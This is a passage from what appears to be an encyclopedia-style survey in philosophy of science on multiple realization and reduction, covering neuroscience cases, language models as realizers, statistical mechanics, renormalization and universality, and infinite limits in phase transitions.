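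The later verdict is more convincing, since the two eyes form an image by quite different optics. But the reversal shows how much the verdict depends on the level of description, which the four conditions don't specify. Mark Couch objected in 2018 that scientists in the same field may also disagree about how to classify things. Polger and Shapiro replied that a science's classifications are evidence about real kinds, and that like any evidence they can be mistaken.

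### Rewired ferrets and memory molecules

Opponents of reduction often appealed to plasticity, the brain's ability to move a function to new tissue. In one striking set of experiments, Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Visual signals then reached the auditory cortex.

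Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rewired one side of the brain in ferrets and trained them to respond in one way to light and in another to sound. During training, only the normal side received visual signals. The researchers then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served, and the ferrets gave the response they had learned for light rather than the one for sound. They could also distinguish striped patterns through this pathway, but it could not resolve stripes as fine as the normal pathway could.

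Polger and Shapiro deny that this is multiple realization, because the rewired ferrets see less well than normal ones. That is a weak reason by itself, since a short-sighted person still sees. Polger's 2024 article in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives a better reason, which is that the rewired auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur had found clusters of cells there that respond to lines at particular angles, as in normal visual cortex. The ferrets may therefore have seen with the same kind of circuit in a different place. If so, the experiment shows only that the location of vision can change, which is not enough to support Fodor's argument.

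In 2003 John Bickle conceded that brain systems differ greatly between species, but argued that the molecules that realize lasting memories do not. In fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, a messenger molecule called cAMP activates an enzyme, PKA, which activates a protein called CREB. CREB switches on genes that help preserve changes in the connections between nerve cells. By altering a single protein in this chain, researchers have bred animals that learn normally and remember for a short time but don't form lasting memories. Mice with a disrupted CREB gene, for example, could remember a frightening experience half an hour later but did much worse after a day.

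Bickle expected more such discoveries, because the molecules that cells depend on evolve very slowly. Aizawa replied in 2007 that the proteins in this chain, and the DNA that codes for them, differ between species. But those differences may matter no more than which metal a corkscrew is made of. Figdor's stronger objection is that finding a mechanism in simple animals doesn't show that it is the only one, or that it has the same role in animals with more complex brains.

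CREB is also active outside the nervous system. In the liver it helps control glucose production, which is not a form of memory. Activating the chain is therefore not sufficient for forming a memory, and any two-way link between memory and molecules must also include the circuit the cells belong to. These circuits differ between species. Polger notes that memory depends on the hippocampus in people and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Although he is one of the premise's leading critics, he writes that memory is "probably multiply realizable".

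### Many circuits, one rhythm

Some of the best evidence for compensatory differences comes from the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. In a small circuit there, groups of neurons fire in a repeating sequence that drives the muscles that filter food. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses (connections between neurons). They combined 150 sets of neurons with 135,000 settings of the synapses to make 20.25 million circuits. About 450,000 of these, or 2 per cent, matched recordings from living lobsters on every measure the researchers used. Some circuits produced almost indistinguishable rhythms from neurons and synapses with widely different properties.

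Real animals vary too. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) measured the same identified neuron in different crabs and found that three of its potassium currents varied two- to fourfold between animals. Sakurai and Katz (2017) studied two species of sea slug that swim by bending from side to side. The species use corresponding neurons but connect them differently. Sakurai and Katz used a drug to block certain synapses in one species, which stopped its swimming rhythm. The rhythm returned when they used a computer to supply artificial connections arranged as in the other species.

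Xie and colleagues (2024) found that pain-signaling nerve cells in mice can reach about the same excitability with different combinations of three types of sodium channel. Freshly removed cells relied mainly on one type, but after four days in a dish they relied on the other two. Inflammation caused a similar shift in living mice, which changed how well a drug that blocks one of the channels relieved their pain. Horgan had only speculated about such variation within one individual. These cells come closer to Putnam's own example than the lobster does, though their excitability is only one contributor to pain.

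These cases meet Polger and Shapiro's third condition, because the differences help to produce the common result. A critic could still appeal to the fourth and say that stronger and weaker synapses are like longer and shorter minute hands. This objection is harder to apply to the sea slugs, whose circuits are wired differently. The pain cells are somewhere in between. Their channels are different proteins, but all carry sodium into the cell, so a reductionist could identify excitability with some property of the total current.

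Whether two circuits count as the same kind may also depend on what one wants to predict. Tang and colleagues reported in 2012 that the crab rhythm keeps its timing between 7 and 23 °C. At higher temperatures the timing varied more between animals, especially among those kept in cold water, and eventually the rhythm broke down. The circuits are therefore one kind for someone predicting normal digestion but several kinds for someone predicting failure in the heat, as one would expect if kinds are relative, which is Block's view.

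Biologists call the ability of different structures to do the same job *degeneracy*. Figdor argues that neuroscientists have adopted this idea as their own version of multiple realization, and cites Price and Friston (2002), who scanned healthy people doing tasks that involve the meanings of words and pictures. They also scanned patients who could still do the tasks normally despite damage to the areas that were active in the healthy group. The patients used entirely different areas. If two wholly separate structures can each perform a function, it fails only when both are damaged, so the smallest number of injuries that causes a deficit measures the degree of degeneracy.

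Figdor is careful about what counts as multiple realization. People can read a word by recognizing it whole or by sounding it out, and these routes use different parts of the brain. If psychologists treat the routes as two functions, the example doesn't qualify. In the cautious version of the test, different structures must carry out the same step of the same strategy.

Aizawa and Gillett argue that many human psychological properties have different neural realizers, both within one person and between people. Much of their evidence concerns an early visual area of the cortex, whose detailed wiring varies among macaques of the same species. In living animals, a small share of the spines on which neurons there receive signals appear or vanish over months. But Aizawa and Gillett admit that nobody has connected these variations to a particular cognitive ability. Until someone does, the findings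 show only that brains vary, and Polger and Shapiro never denied that.

Mazviita Chirimuuta objected in 2018 that Polger and Shapiro's conditions fit corkscrews better than living things. Biologists study robustness, the capacity of a system to keep working when its lower-level mechanisms change, and she thought the fourth condition would rule out many cases of it. Polger and Shapiro answered that describing a system by its function may be a good research method but doesn't show that anything else could perform that function. That is logically right, but the lobster simulations don't depend on that inference, because Prinz, Bucher and Marder built the alternatives and ran them.

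Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, argue that natural cases of multiple realization are relatively uncommon. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* argues that they are not scarce even by Polger and Shapiro's standard. The identity theory also has few examples. Ronald Endicott complained in 2017 that Polger and Shapiro's book named few, if any, psychological states that are identical to specific brain states. Polger and Shapiro expect that some psychological kinds are neural kinds and others have several realizers.

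### Programs and neural networks

In 1974 Fodor expected machines to be a problem for reduction. If an automaton could have the states that psychologists study without having neurons, then no neural kind would match those states. He concluded that the classical version of the unity of science was "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation". He added that its supporters had never meant it to be refutable by the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs in the 1950s.

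In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), Polger and Shapiro suspect that the comparison with computers is a main reason philosophers find the premise obvious. If the mind is a program, it could seemingly run on different hardware. But a process that can be described as a computation need not be one. Digestion takes undigested food as input and gives digested food as output, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer. In their 2016 book, they also argued that two systems can behave alike in the same circumstances without having the same psychological function. By that standard, fluent conversation would not be enough to show that a language model shares a psychological kind with the person talking to it.

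McGrath and Russin therefore consider what happens inside the models. They regard deep neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting the connections between simple units, as the most plausible artificial realizers of human abilities so far. Manning and colleagues (2020) showed that a sentence's grammatical structure can be recovered from a language model's internal states. This does not show that the model uses the structure, but Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models prevented from developing one such internal structure were worse at grammar. If models and people both use grammatical structure to process sentences, they may share a psychological kind despite having very different realizers.

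McGrath and Russin say that a conclusive case for any particular ability needs more technical and philosophical work. The evidence concerns grammar and doesn't suggest that the models feel hunger or pain. But a single shared kind would refute the claim that every psychological kind matches a neural one.

A defender of the identity theory might answer that a network can have brain areas too, if a prefrontal cortex is defined by the job it does. McGrath and Russin reply that "prefrontal cortex" would then name something that can exist in either tissue or silicon. The theory would then keep mental states identical to brain states only by making brain states multiply realizable.

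Polger and Shapiro also object that even if minds are programs, a fact about computation can't explain why there are sciences of meteorology and geology, because weather and rock formation aren't programs. They add that multiple realization in economics, even if it were common, would not establish it in psychology. Its absence from psychology wouldn't rule it out in economics either. If neuroscientists matched every psychological state with a kind of brain activity, people could still pay with coins or bank balances, which seem to do the same job in different ways, much as clockwork and digital watches do.

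## Why unlike things follow the same law, from 1997

Coins, shells and bank balances have little in common physically, yet economists hope to find laws that cover all of them. In 1997 Jerry Fodor, who had based his case against reduction on examples like this, admitted that he could not explain how such laws are possible. As Loewer quotes him, he marvelled that the motions of countless particles "manage somehow to converge on stable macro-level properties". "So then, why is there anything except physics?" Fodor asked. He suggested that this question was almost as hard to answer as why there is anything at all.

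The puzzle is awkward for Fodor because his argument needs realizers that are physically different from each other. The less they have in common, the more a law that holds for all of them looks like a coincidence.

Loewer considers the reply that economics has basic laws of its own, in addition to those of physics. He imagines two worlds with the same physical facts and the same physical laws. Gresham's law is a basic law in the first world but not in the second. Since the particles move in the same way, the same gold coins disappear from circulation in both. The same coins would also have stayed in circulation in both if the government had not printed paper money. Economists in the two worlds make the same predictions with the same success. Loewer allows that the worlds might differ in whether Gresham's law would still hold if physics were Newtonian, but no experiment could test that. He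 thinks the extra law explains nothing, so any explanation of these regularities must come from physics.

### Selection and design

Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends, and others contain an electronic sensor. Nearly all switch off the heating when the room is warm enough, because manufacturers don't sell those that don't. David Papineau argued in 1993 that natural selection can explain shared effects in living things in the same way. Physically different states may have the same effect because organisms with that effect survived, and the states need not have anything else in common.

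Selection may also explain why the realizers differ. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, points out that selection acts on what a structure does, regardless of how it does it. If two molecules copy themselves equally well, selection cannot favour one over the other. As molecules combine into larger units, there are more ways to do the same job. Rosenberg thinks it overwhelmingly probable that different realizers will result, and the varied circuits that drive crabs' stomachs fit this expectation.

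But on this account, laws that link a function to its realizers hold only for a time. Competing organisms keep adapting to each other, so sooner or later one of them evolves a new way to perform the function. Rosenberg's example is the generalization that all genes consist of DNA. Biologists had to add RNA when they discovered retroviruses, and Rosenberg would add prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, which pass on their shape to other proteins. He expects such laws to be replaced even faster in the social sciences, where competitors respond to each other more quickly.

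The example supports Rosenberg less than it seems to, because selection permits different realizers but doesn't guarantee them. Every known cell still stores its genes in DNA, after more than three billion years of competition. Once the rest of the cell depends on one mechanism, a rival mechanism may be unable to replace it.

A more general difficulty is that selection explains only the effects it selected for, but a science needs many generalizations about the same kind of thing. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, adds that the members of the kind must be alike for a reason. A chemist who has measured the boiling point of one pure sample of ether knows it for every sample, because they all have the same molecular structure. A zoologist who has found the kidneys in one leopard frog knows roughly where they are in the others, because the frogs share a history. Samples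 of jade are not united by either a common molecular structure or a shared history.

Fodor suggested in 1974 that any two things must resemble each other in countless ways, however different they are physically, and that the special sciences might study some of those resemblances. Millikan replies that resemblances without a common reason are accidents, so they don't justify expecting the next case to be similar. She concludes that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be different sciences.

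Block thought there might be more unity than this, because the laws of nature limit how a mind can be built. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup. Block called this the Disney Principle. He guessed that nothing wholly liquid or gaseous could think, and that there might be only two workable designs: one that follows explicit rules, like a conventional program, and one that learns by adjusting connections, like a neural network.

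Selection has to work within these limits. An eye must let light through to a sensitive surface without scrambling it, and few materials are transparent enough, so separately evolved eyes should resemble each other in how they work. Selection alone would give us reason to expect only that they all see. Block expected more variety in materials than in design, because selection enforces likeness only in design.

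Block admitted that nobody knows how strict the limits are, and Papineau did not accept this part of the argument. Block also warned against inventing evolutionary explanations too freely. For example, the distraction pain causes seems useful because it makes a creature attend to its injury, but it would hinder someone with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear.

### Probabilities from the beginning of the universe

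Selection can't explain why gases and magnets obey general laws. David Albert and Barry Loewer looked for an explanation that would cover everything, and found one in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates heat to the motion of molecules. They combined three assumptions:

1. the fundamental laws of motion;
2. the *Past Hypothesis*, that the universe began in a particular state of very low entropy;
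3. a probability distribution that treats all the microscopic arrangements compatible with that beginning as equally likely.

Together these three assumptions give a probability to every physical event. If physical facts determine all other facts, the assumptions also give a probability to every event in economics and psychology. On this view, a law of a special science is a regularity that the assumptions make highly probable.

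A gas shows how this can work. The laws of motion allow all the air in a box to gather in the left half, but very few arrangements of the molecules put them all there. With 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all on the left at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and the share on the left typically differs from one half by only about three parts in a trillion. The air spreads out evenly without any coordination among the molecules, because nearly every arrangement is close to even.

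Loewer's approach also suggests an answer to Philip Kitcher's point that London's long run of years in which more boys than girls were born would look like a coincidence to a physicist who traced every conception. In Arbuthnot's records, about 51.6 per cent of the children were boys. If each birth has that chance of producing a boy, boys will outnumber girls in more than 99.9 per cent of years with 10,000 births. The physicist lacked a probability, which Albert and Loewer's third assumption is supposed to provide. Biologists still have to explain why the chance is 51.6 per cent.

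The Past Hypothesis is included because the basic laws of motion work almost equally well in both directions of time, while the laws of economics do not. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* explains Loewer's idea that the special beginning gives history the shape of a tree, with many more branches towards the future than towards the past.

This answers part of Fodor's puzzle. In *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?*, Franklin (2020) distinguishes two ways in which a phenomenon can survive changes at a lower level. It is *robust* if it survives changes that the system could actually undergo. It is *multiply realized* if it also occurs in systems that could not turn into each other. The molecules in a container of carbon dioxide keep moving without affecting the pressure, so the pressure is robust. It is also multiply realized, because neon can have the same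 pressure and carbon dioxide won't turn into neon within the age of the universe.

Statistical mechanics explains both facts about thin gases, because the calculation uses the number of molecules but not their kind. Money is harder to explain this way. Albert and Loewer's assumptions imply that Gresham's law has some probability, but nobody can calculate it. Even if the probability turned out to be equally high for gold coins and cocoa beans, one could still ask why the two agree.

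### One curve for eight fluids

Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, argued in 2000 that physicists had already solved a puzzle like Fodor's. He later put the point as two questions, which Franklin quotes. The first is why a particular system shows a pattern, and the second is why different systems show the same pattern. Batterman thought that even a complete answer to the first does not answer the second.

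His main example was the behaviour of matter near a critical point. As a liquid and its vapour heat up in a sealed container, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser. At the critical temperature, 31 °C for carbon dioxide, the difference between them disappears.

In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim compared measurements for neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. Their critical temperatures range from about 44 K for neon to 290 K for xenon. Guggenheim divided each temperature by the fluid's critical temperature, T꜀, and each density by its density at the critical point. The measurements for all eight fluids then fell close to a single curve. He described the difference D between the two rescaled densities by the formula

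D = 3.5 × (1 − T/T꜀)^(1/3).

At 1 per cent below the critical temperature, the densities of the liquid and the vapour differ by about 75 per cent of the critical density.

Some of this agreement arises because the eight fluids consist of small, fairly round molecules that attract and repel each other in similar ways, so the fluids behave almost identically after rescaling. Water does not fit the curve well, but very close to the critical point its density difference also shrinks as a power of 1 − T/T꜀, with the same exponent as xenon.

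The same exponent also describes magnetic crystals in which the atoms can point in only two opposite directions. The atoms lose their alignment at a critical temperature. Heller and Benedek measured an exponent of 0.335 for manganese fluoride in 1962, and later experiments on fluids gave values between about 0.32 and 0.33. Theorists have calculated 0.3264 from the Ising model, the grid of two-way magnets that Chen used, so Guggenheim's one third was a good approximation. Physicists call this agreement between fluids and magnets *universality*, and say that systems with the same exponents belong to the same universality class.

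### A renormalization by hand

Physicists explain universality with the renormalization group, a set of methods they developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. They coarse-grain a system repeatedly and see which of its features survive. The mathematics is long for magnets and fluids, but a simpler problem called percolation shows how the method works.

A simple model of a porous rock is a flat triangular grid of sites, each open with probability p. When p is low, the open sites form small clusters. Above a threshold p꜀, one cluster extends across the whole rock and water can flow through. As p approaches the threshold, the typical size of the large clusters, ξ, grows in proportion to |p − p꜀|^(−ν). The task is to find the exponent ν.

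1. Divide the grid into triangles of three sites, and replace each triangle by a single site that is open if at least two of the three were. The new sites form another triangular grid, with a spacing √3 times as large.
2. All three sites are open with probability p³, and exactly two are open with probability 3p²(1 − p). A new site is therefore open with probability p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).
3. At the threshold the rock looks the same on every scale, so p′ must equal p. This happens when p is 0, ½ or 1. The values 0 and 1 describe a completely closed and a completely open rock, so the threshold is ½.
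4. The slope of p′ is 6p − 6p², which is 3/2 at the threshold. Each step therefore multiplies a small distance from the threshold by 1.5.
5. The clusters have not changed, but the new spacing is larger, so ξ measured in spacings is smaller by a factor of √3. Multiplying the distance by 1.5 must therefore divide ξ by √3, which means that 1.5^ν = √3. So ν = ln √3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.35.

Smirnov and Werner proved in 2001 that the exact value is 4/3, so the calculation is off by less than 2 per cent. The error arises because the majority rule sometimes joins clusters that don't touch or separates clusters that do. If p starts away from the threshold, repeated steps take it to one of the two extremes. In a rock that starts at p = 0.45, p falls to 0.425, 0.389, 0.336, 0.263, 0.171 and 0.077, so the rock is closed on a large scale.

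Two rocks can differ microscopically and still have the same exponent. Suppose every site in both rocks has two pores, each open with probability q. In the first rock a site is open if either pore is, so the probability p that a site is open is 1 − (1 − q)². In the second rock both pores have to be open, so p = q². Water gets through the first rock once q exceeds 0.293, and through the second once q exceeds 0.707. But near the threshold p changes √2 times as fast as q in both rocks. A constant factor like this affects the size of the clusters but not the exponent, which is still 1.35.

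The difference between these rocks disappears once one calculates p. Other differences take several steps to disappear. Suppose open sites tend to clump, so each site's state depends on sites up to nine spacings away. After four steps the spacing is nine times as large, and the clumping reaches only about one new spacing. Some features never disappear. If the influence of distant sites falls off slowly enough, the exponent can change. The number of dimensions also matters, because coarse-graining a solid block gives another solid block. In three dimensions, ν is about 0.88.

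For fluids and magnets, theorists use a more general version, whose steps Franklin (2019) sets out in *Universality Reduced*. They begin with a formula for each system's energy. Its main terms depend on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the quantity that changes at the critical point, such as density or magnetization. Other terms represent the details of each material. When theorists repeatedly coarse-grain the formula near the critical point, these terms shrink towards zero. Xenon and manganese fluoride have the same main terms, so they have the same exponents. In a magnet whose atoms can point in any direction, the symmetry is different and the exponent is about 0.37.

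Franklin argues in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* that only this version, and not methods based on grouping sites, adequately explains universality. Percolation on a square grid supports him. Its exponent should also be 4/3, but grouping the sites in fours and counting a block as open when a path crosses it gives 1.64 by the same reasoning. The two hand calculations show why details stop mattering within each grid, but they do not show that the two grids have the same exponent.

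### Is the explanation reductive?

Batterman argued that universality is the same thing as multiple realizability, and that it defeats the usual reductionist account of explanation. Deriving xenon's exponent from the forces between xenon atoms would explain that exponent. Seven more derivations would explain the exponents of the other seven fluids, but the agreement between them could still be a coincidence. The renormalization group explains the agreement by showing that the microscopic differences between the fluids don't affect the exponent. In a passage that Franklin quotes, Batterman says that such methods "are not bottom-up derivational explanations". He also holds that they depend essentially on an infinite limit, a claim that has been disputed separately since 2002.

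Margaret Morrison agreed that the explanation is irreducible, but for a different reason. She wrote that the renormalization group is a "source of physical information" and not only a way to calculate. Franklin reads her as saying that physicists have to assume a critical system looks the same on every scale, and cannot derive this assumption from facts about molecules.

Jeremy Butterfield replied that the procedure starts with microscopic models and derives the large-scale behavior of each in turn. The result is a family of reductions of the type Nagel described, unified by the fact that the derivations all arrive at the same large-scale behavior. Reutlinger (2017), in *Are causal facts really explanatorily emergent?*, also defends these explanations as reductive. His opponents, James Ladyman and Don Ross, had used such explanations to argue that physics cannot explain some facts about higher-level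 causes.

In *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, Saatsi and Reutlinger base their reply on the theory that explaining something means showing what it depends on. The exponent of a two-way magnet, for instance, depends on the number of dimensions. It is about 0.326 in a solid block and exactly ⅛ in a flat sheet. Stating this dependence requires no laws beyond those of the parts.

Franklin thinks these replies neglect the step that matters most to Batterman and Morrison, the assumption that the system looks the same on every scale. He argues that molecules explain why this is approximately true. Boiling a liquid normally takes energy, because its molecules attract each other. At the critical point it takes none, and a tiny change in pressure produces a huge change in volume. Nothing then stops a bubble of vapour from growing, so the fluid contains bubbles of every size. The bubbles scatter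 light and can turn a clear fluid milky white. In a real container, the fluid looks the same only over a limited range of scales, but that range is wide enough for the calculation to work.

This is a good sketch of how the reduction would go. Franklin concedes that the argument is hard to make quantitative. He also assumes that physicists can explain the shared symmetry from the microscopic physics, which is easier for some systems than for others. In a two-way magnet, the symmetry is present from the start because up and down are equivalent for every atom. Dense and thin regions of a fluid have no such obvious equivalence, and become equivalent only near the critical point.

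Franklin also accepts much of what Batterman says, agreeing in the 2020 paper that going through the systems one at a time merely restates that they behave alike. An explanation has to identify something the systems share and show that their differences have no effect. Lithium, sodium and potassium melt at different temperatures and burn with different colours, but they all conduct electricity well, partly because each atom has a single outer electron. Franklin calls the explanation reductive if the shared feature and the irrelevance of the differences both follow from lower-level facts.

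The two sides agree that a pile of separate derivations is not enough. They disagree about whether a derivation that discards detail still counts as reduction, and the reductionists have the better case. The percolation exponent came from the probability p and some arithmetic, without any separate law about large clusters. An ideal reasoner could coarse-grain every microscopic model, notice that many of them lead to the same result, and see why. Universality is therefore no evidence against deducibility. It does support Putnam's point about the peg and the board, that adding microscopic detail need not improve an explanation, but the better explanation in this case is also physics. If universality is a form of multiple realizability, as Batterman says, it is a form that physics can reduce, as it can temperature.

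### Economics and psychology

Batterman hoped that his answer would extend to the special sciences. It worked in physics because theorists had microscopic models, a rule for coarse-graining them, and a proof or calculation that their differences shrink. Nobody has all three for an economy or a brain. McKenzie remarks that solids and liquids, unlike brains and economies, are simple enough for a definitive analysis. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, thinks it naive to expect the answers from physics to carry over automatically. He suggests looking for structures of intermediate size, such as patterns of connection between parts. He adds that a theory of the whole brain will be possible only if much of the detail about neurons turns out not to matter.

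The closest economic counterpart to a critical exponent comes from stock markets. In 1998 Gopikrishnan and colleagues found that the chance of a price movement above a given size falls roughly as the cube of that size, so movements twice as large are about eight times as rare. Researchers found similar exponents in other markets. Theorists have proposed several models of trading that produce the pattern, but they have not shown that realistic traders must end up in the same universality class.

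One older result does apply to people as well as to particles. If we add independent random quantities with the same distribution in pairs and divide each sum by √2, the spread stays the same but the lopsidedness of the distribution falls by a factor of √2. After ten rounds, each result combines 1,024 of the original quantities, and the lopsidedness is 1/32 of what it was. The distribution approaches the bell curve, much as the rocks approach one of the two extremes. This helps to explain why heights and many test scores follow similar curves although their causes differ. But the explanation requires the separate causes to be largely independent, and they aren't when traders copy each other in a panic.

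Gresham's law needs a different explanation, though that explanation can have the form Franklin describes. In each case, people can settle a debt with either of two coins but can get more for one of them elsewhere. The metal and size of the coins make no further difference, because their owners care only about what the coins will buy. Oppenheim and Putnam cited this explanation by individual choices in 1958, and it needs no calculation from physics. It leaves a psychological version of Fodor's puzzle, which is why people with different brains make the same choice. Selection and learning are plausible answers, since anyone who keeps giving away the better coin loses money and has a reason to stop.

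## Whether infinite limits block derivation, from 2002

Batterman's case against reduction also depends on infinite limits. In "The Devil in the Details" (2002) he argued that physicists cannot explain phase transitions, such as boiling or the loss of magnetism in hot iron, without treating a sample as if it had infinitely many particles. Anderson had written in 1972 that for large systems it is "not only convenient but essential" to recognize that phase transitions are mathematically sharp. But every real sample is finite, so if sharp transitions exist only in the infinite limit, it seems that nobody could derive them from a theory of the sample's atoms.

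### Why a finite sample has no singularity

Physicists calculate the thermal properties of a system from its partition function. If the possible states of the system have energies E₁, E₂ and so on, the partition function at temperature T is

Z = e^(−E₁/kT) + e^(−E₂/kT) + …

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The free energy is F = −kT ln Z, and the rates at which F changes give quantities such as the energy and the magnetization. Textbooks define a phase transition as a singularity in F, which is roughly a point where F or one of its rates of change jumps or becomes infinite. The argument then runs as follows.

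1. A block of N atoms that can each point up or down has 2ᴺ states, so Z is a sum of 2ᴺ terms.
2. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature above absolute zero. A finite sum of such terms is also positive and smooth, and so is its logarithm.
3. F therefore has no singularity, however large N is.
4. Real magnets have finitely many atoms, so by the textbook definition no real magnet undergoes a phase transition.

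Yet iron does lose its magnetism at 770 °C. In 2001 the philosopher Craig Callender blamed the puzzle on the definition of phase transitions as singularities. Batterman kept that definition, arguing in 2005 that phase transitions are real physical discontinuities and that physicists are right to represent them by singularities.

The four steps are valid, but they leave out how abruptly a smooth function can change. Suppose N water molecules must be all frozen or all liquid. Let x be the free energy per molecule that the sample saves by melting, divided by kT, so x is negative below the melting point and positive above it. Then Z is proportional to 1 + e^(Nx), and the sample is liquid for a fraction e^(Nx)/(1 + e^(Nx)) of the time. This fraction is a smooth function of x for every N. With the measured heat of melting of ice, it rises from 1 to 99 per cent over roughly 95 kelvins if N is 10,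 and over about 10⁻²⁰ of a kelvin if N is 10²³.

For finite N, F stays smooth because no real value of x makes 1 + e^(Nx) zero. But the complex numbers x = ±iπ/N do, and they approach the melting point, x = 0, as N grows. Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee showed in 1952 that phase transitions can arise in this way in general. Theorists can therefore learn from finite systems where a transition will be and how sharp it will become.

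### Limits of properties and infinite systems

Butterfield's main reply to Batterman, a 2011 paper called "Less Is Different", uses an even simpler case, a graph that stays at −1 until x = −1/N, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1/N, and then stays at 1. The graph has no break for any finite N, but in the limit it jumps at zero. The jump seems mysterious if one asks only whether the graph has a break, but not if one follows its height at each point. At x = 0.001, for example, the graph reaches its limiting height once N is 1,000 and never changes again. Butterfield concludes that physicists often *deduce* novel behaviour by taking a limit, and that emergence does not require a singular limit. McKenzie lists singularities among the features that people associate with emergence, but says nobody has established that novelty requires them.

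John Norton, a philosopher of science, distinguished in 2012 between the limit of a property and the property of an infinite system. As a sphere of radius 1 stretches into a longer and longer ellipsoid with the same waist, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinite cylinder of radius 1, for which the ratio is 2. A very long ellipsoid has a ratio close to 2.36, so the infinite cylinder is the wrong object to study to find it. Norton argued that physicists who take N to infinity usually need only the limit of the properties, which approximately describes a large finite sample. They need not suppose that an infinite sample exists, even as a fiction.

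Callender and Tarun Menon (2013) granted Batterman a little more, allowing that "phase transition" may be a new concept with no exact counterpart in the theory of finite systems. A collection of 10²³ molecules can boil and a collection of ten cannot, but there is no particular number at which a gradual change becomes a transition. They denied that this makes the behaviour of finite samples inexplicable, which seems right. A vague boundary is a problem for kind matching if one insists on exact matches, but an ideal reasoner could calculate the heat capacity of a kettle of water at every temperature without deciding whether to call the steep part a transition.

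### The sharpness of real transitions

These replies depend on real samples being close enough to the limit. For a continuous transition, such as the one in a magnet, theorists can estimate how close. Near the critical temperature, atoms influence each other over a distance of about a/t^ν, where a is the spacing between atoms, t is the relative distance from the critical temperature, and ν is about 0.63 for a magnet whose atoms point up or down. The sample's finite size starts to matter when this distance reaches the width of the sample. A cube of 10²³ atoms is about 4.6 × 10⁷ atoms wide, so

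t ≈ (4.6 × 10⁷)^(−1/0.63) ≈ 10⁻¹².

If the critical temperature were 1,000 K, the transition would be blurred over about a billionth of a kelvin.

The best test comes from liquid helium, which becomes superfluid at about 2.18 K. On Earth the liquid's weight makes its pressure vary with depth, which blurs the transition, so in 1992 John Lipa and colleagues flew a sample on the Space Shuttle. They measured its heat capacity to within two billionths of a kelvin of the transition. By the same kind of estimate, with ν at 0.67, finite size would blur the transition in 10²³ helium atoms only at less than 1/200 of that distance, too close for them to detect. In 1997 they flew helium confined in gaps 57 micrometres wide, where the estimated blurring is some tens of billionths of a kelvin. The instruments could detect blurring of that size, and the peak in the heat capacity was rounded.

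The second flight poses a difficulty for the view that the infinite limit is essential. Theorists had worked out how finite size should round the peak, whereas the theory of infinite helium includes no rounding. The discontinuities that Batterman considers real would also have to lie within a temperature range that no experiment has resolved.

Broken symmetry raises a further difficulty, because the two limits that Norton distinguished give different results for a magnet with no outside field. A finite magnet eventually reverses, so its magnetization averages zero over a long enough time. This is true for every N, so the limit of the average is zero, but an infinite magnet could stay magnetized forever. Which of the two describes a refrigerator magnet depends on how long a reversal takes.

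To reverse, the magnet has to form a wall between an "up" region and a "down" region, and the wall costs energy in proportion to its area A. The waiting time is therefore roughly

τ ≈ τ₀ e^(σA/kT),

where σ is the energy of the wall per unit area and τ₀ is the time between attempts. Take the three-dimensional Ising model at half its critical temperature and let τ₀ be a picosecond. A bar with a cross-section of 5 by 5 atoms then reverses after a few milliseconds. At 7 by 7 it takes about three months, and at 10 by 10 hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. The infinite magnet is the better guide for anything much thicker than that, but only because the theory of the finite one gives such long times.

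Batterman can still appeal to the renormalization group, which explains universality by means of a state that looks the same on every scale. No finite sample is exactly like that. However, in a cube of 10²³ atoms, the block size can be doubled about 25 times before only one block is left. In the class that includes xenon and magnets whose spins point in one of two directions, even the slowest-fading difference between materials shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 at each doubling, or more than a millionfold in total. The infinite limit removes the small difference that remains. This makes the explanation much easier to state, which is a good reason to use the limit, but the explanation does not depend on it.

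### From Newton's laws to the equations of fluids

Estimates like these show that a finite sample can behave almost singularly. It is much harder to prove that atoms obeying known laws do behave as physicists say. In the sixth of the problems he presented in 1900, David Hilbert asked mathematicians to prove this for fluids. He wanted them to develop the limiting processes that Boltzmann had only indicated, which lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua".

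Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, carried out this programme for a thin gas. They started with N hard spheres of diameter ε that obey Newton's laws and bounce off each other without losing energy. The spheres move in a box of side 1 whose opposite faces join, so a sphere that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. The derivation takes two limits.

In the first limit, N goes to infinity and ε to zero while Nε², which they call α, stays fixed. A moving sphere sweeps out a tube whose cross-section is proportional to ε², so α measures how often each sphere collides. The total volume of the spheres is proportional to Nε³, which goes to zero, and that is why the result describes a dilute gas. Deng and colleagues proved that the density f of spheres with a given position and velocity then follows Boltzmann's equation of 1872,

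(∂ₜ + v·∇ₓ) f = αQ(f).

The left side describes how f changes as spheres drift, and Q(f) counts the spheres that collisions knock into a given velocity minus those they knock out of it. Boltzmann calculated the rate of collisions by multiplying the densities of the two kinds of sphere involved. This is correct only if spheres about to collide are statistically independent.

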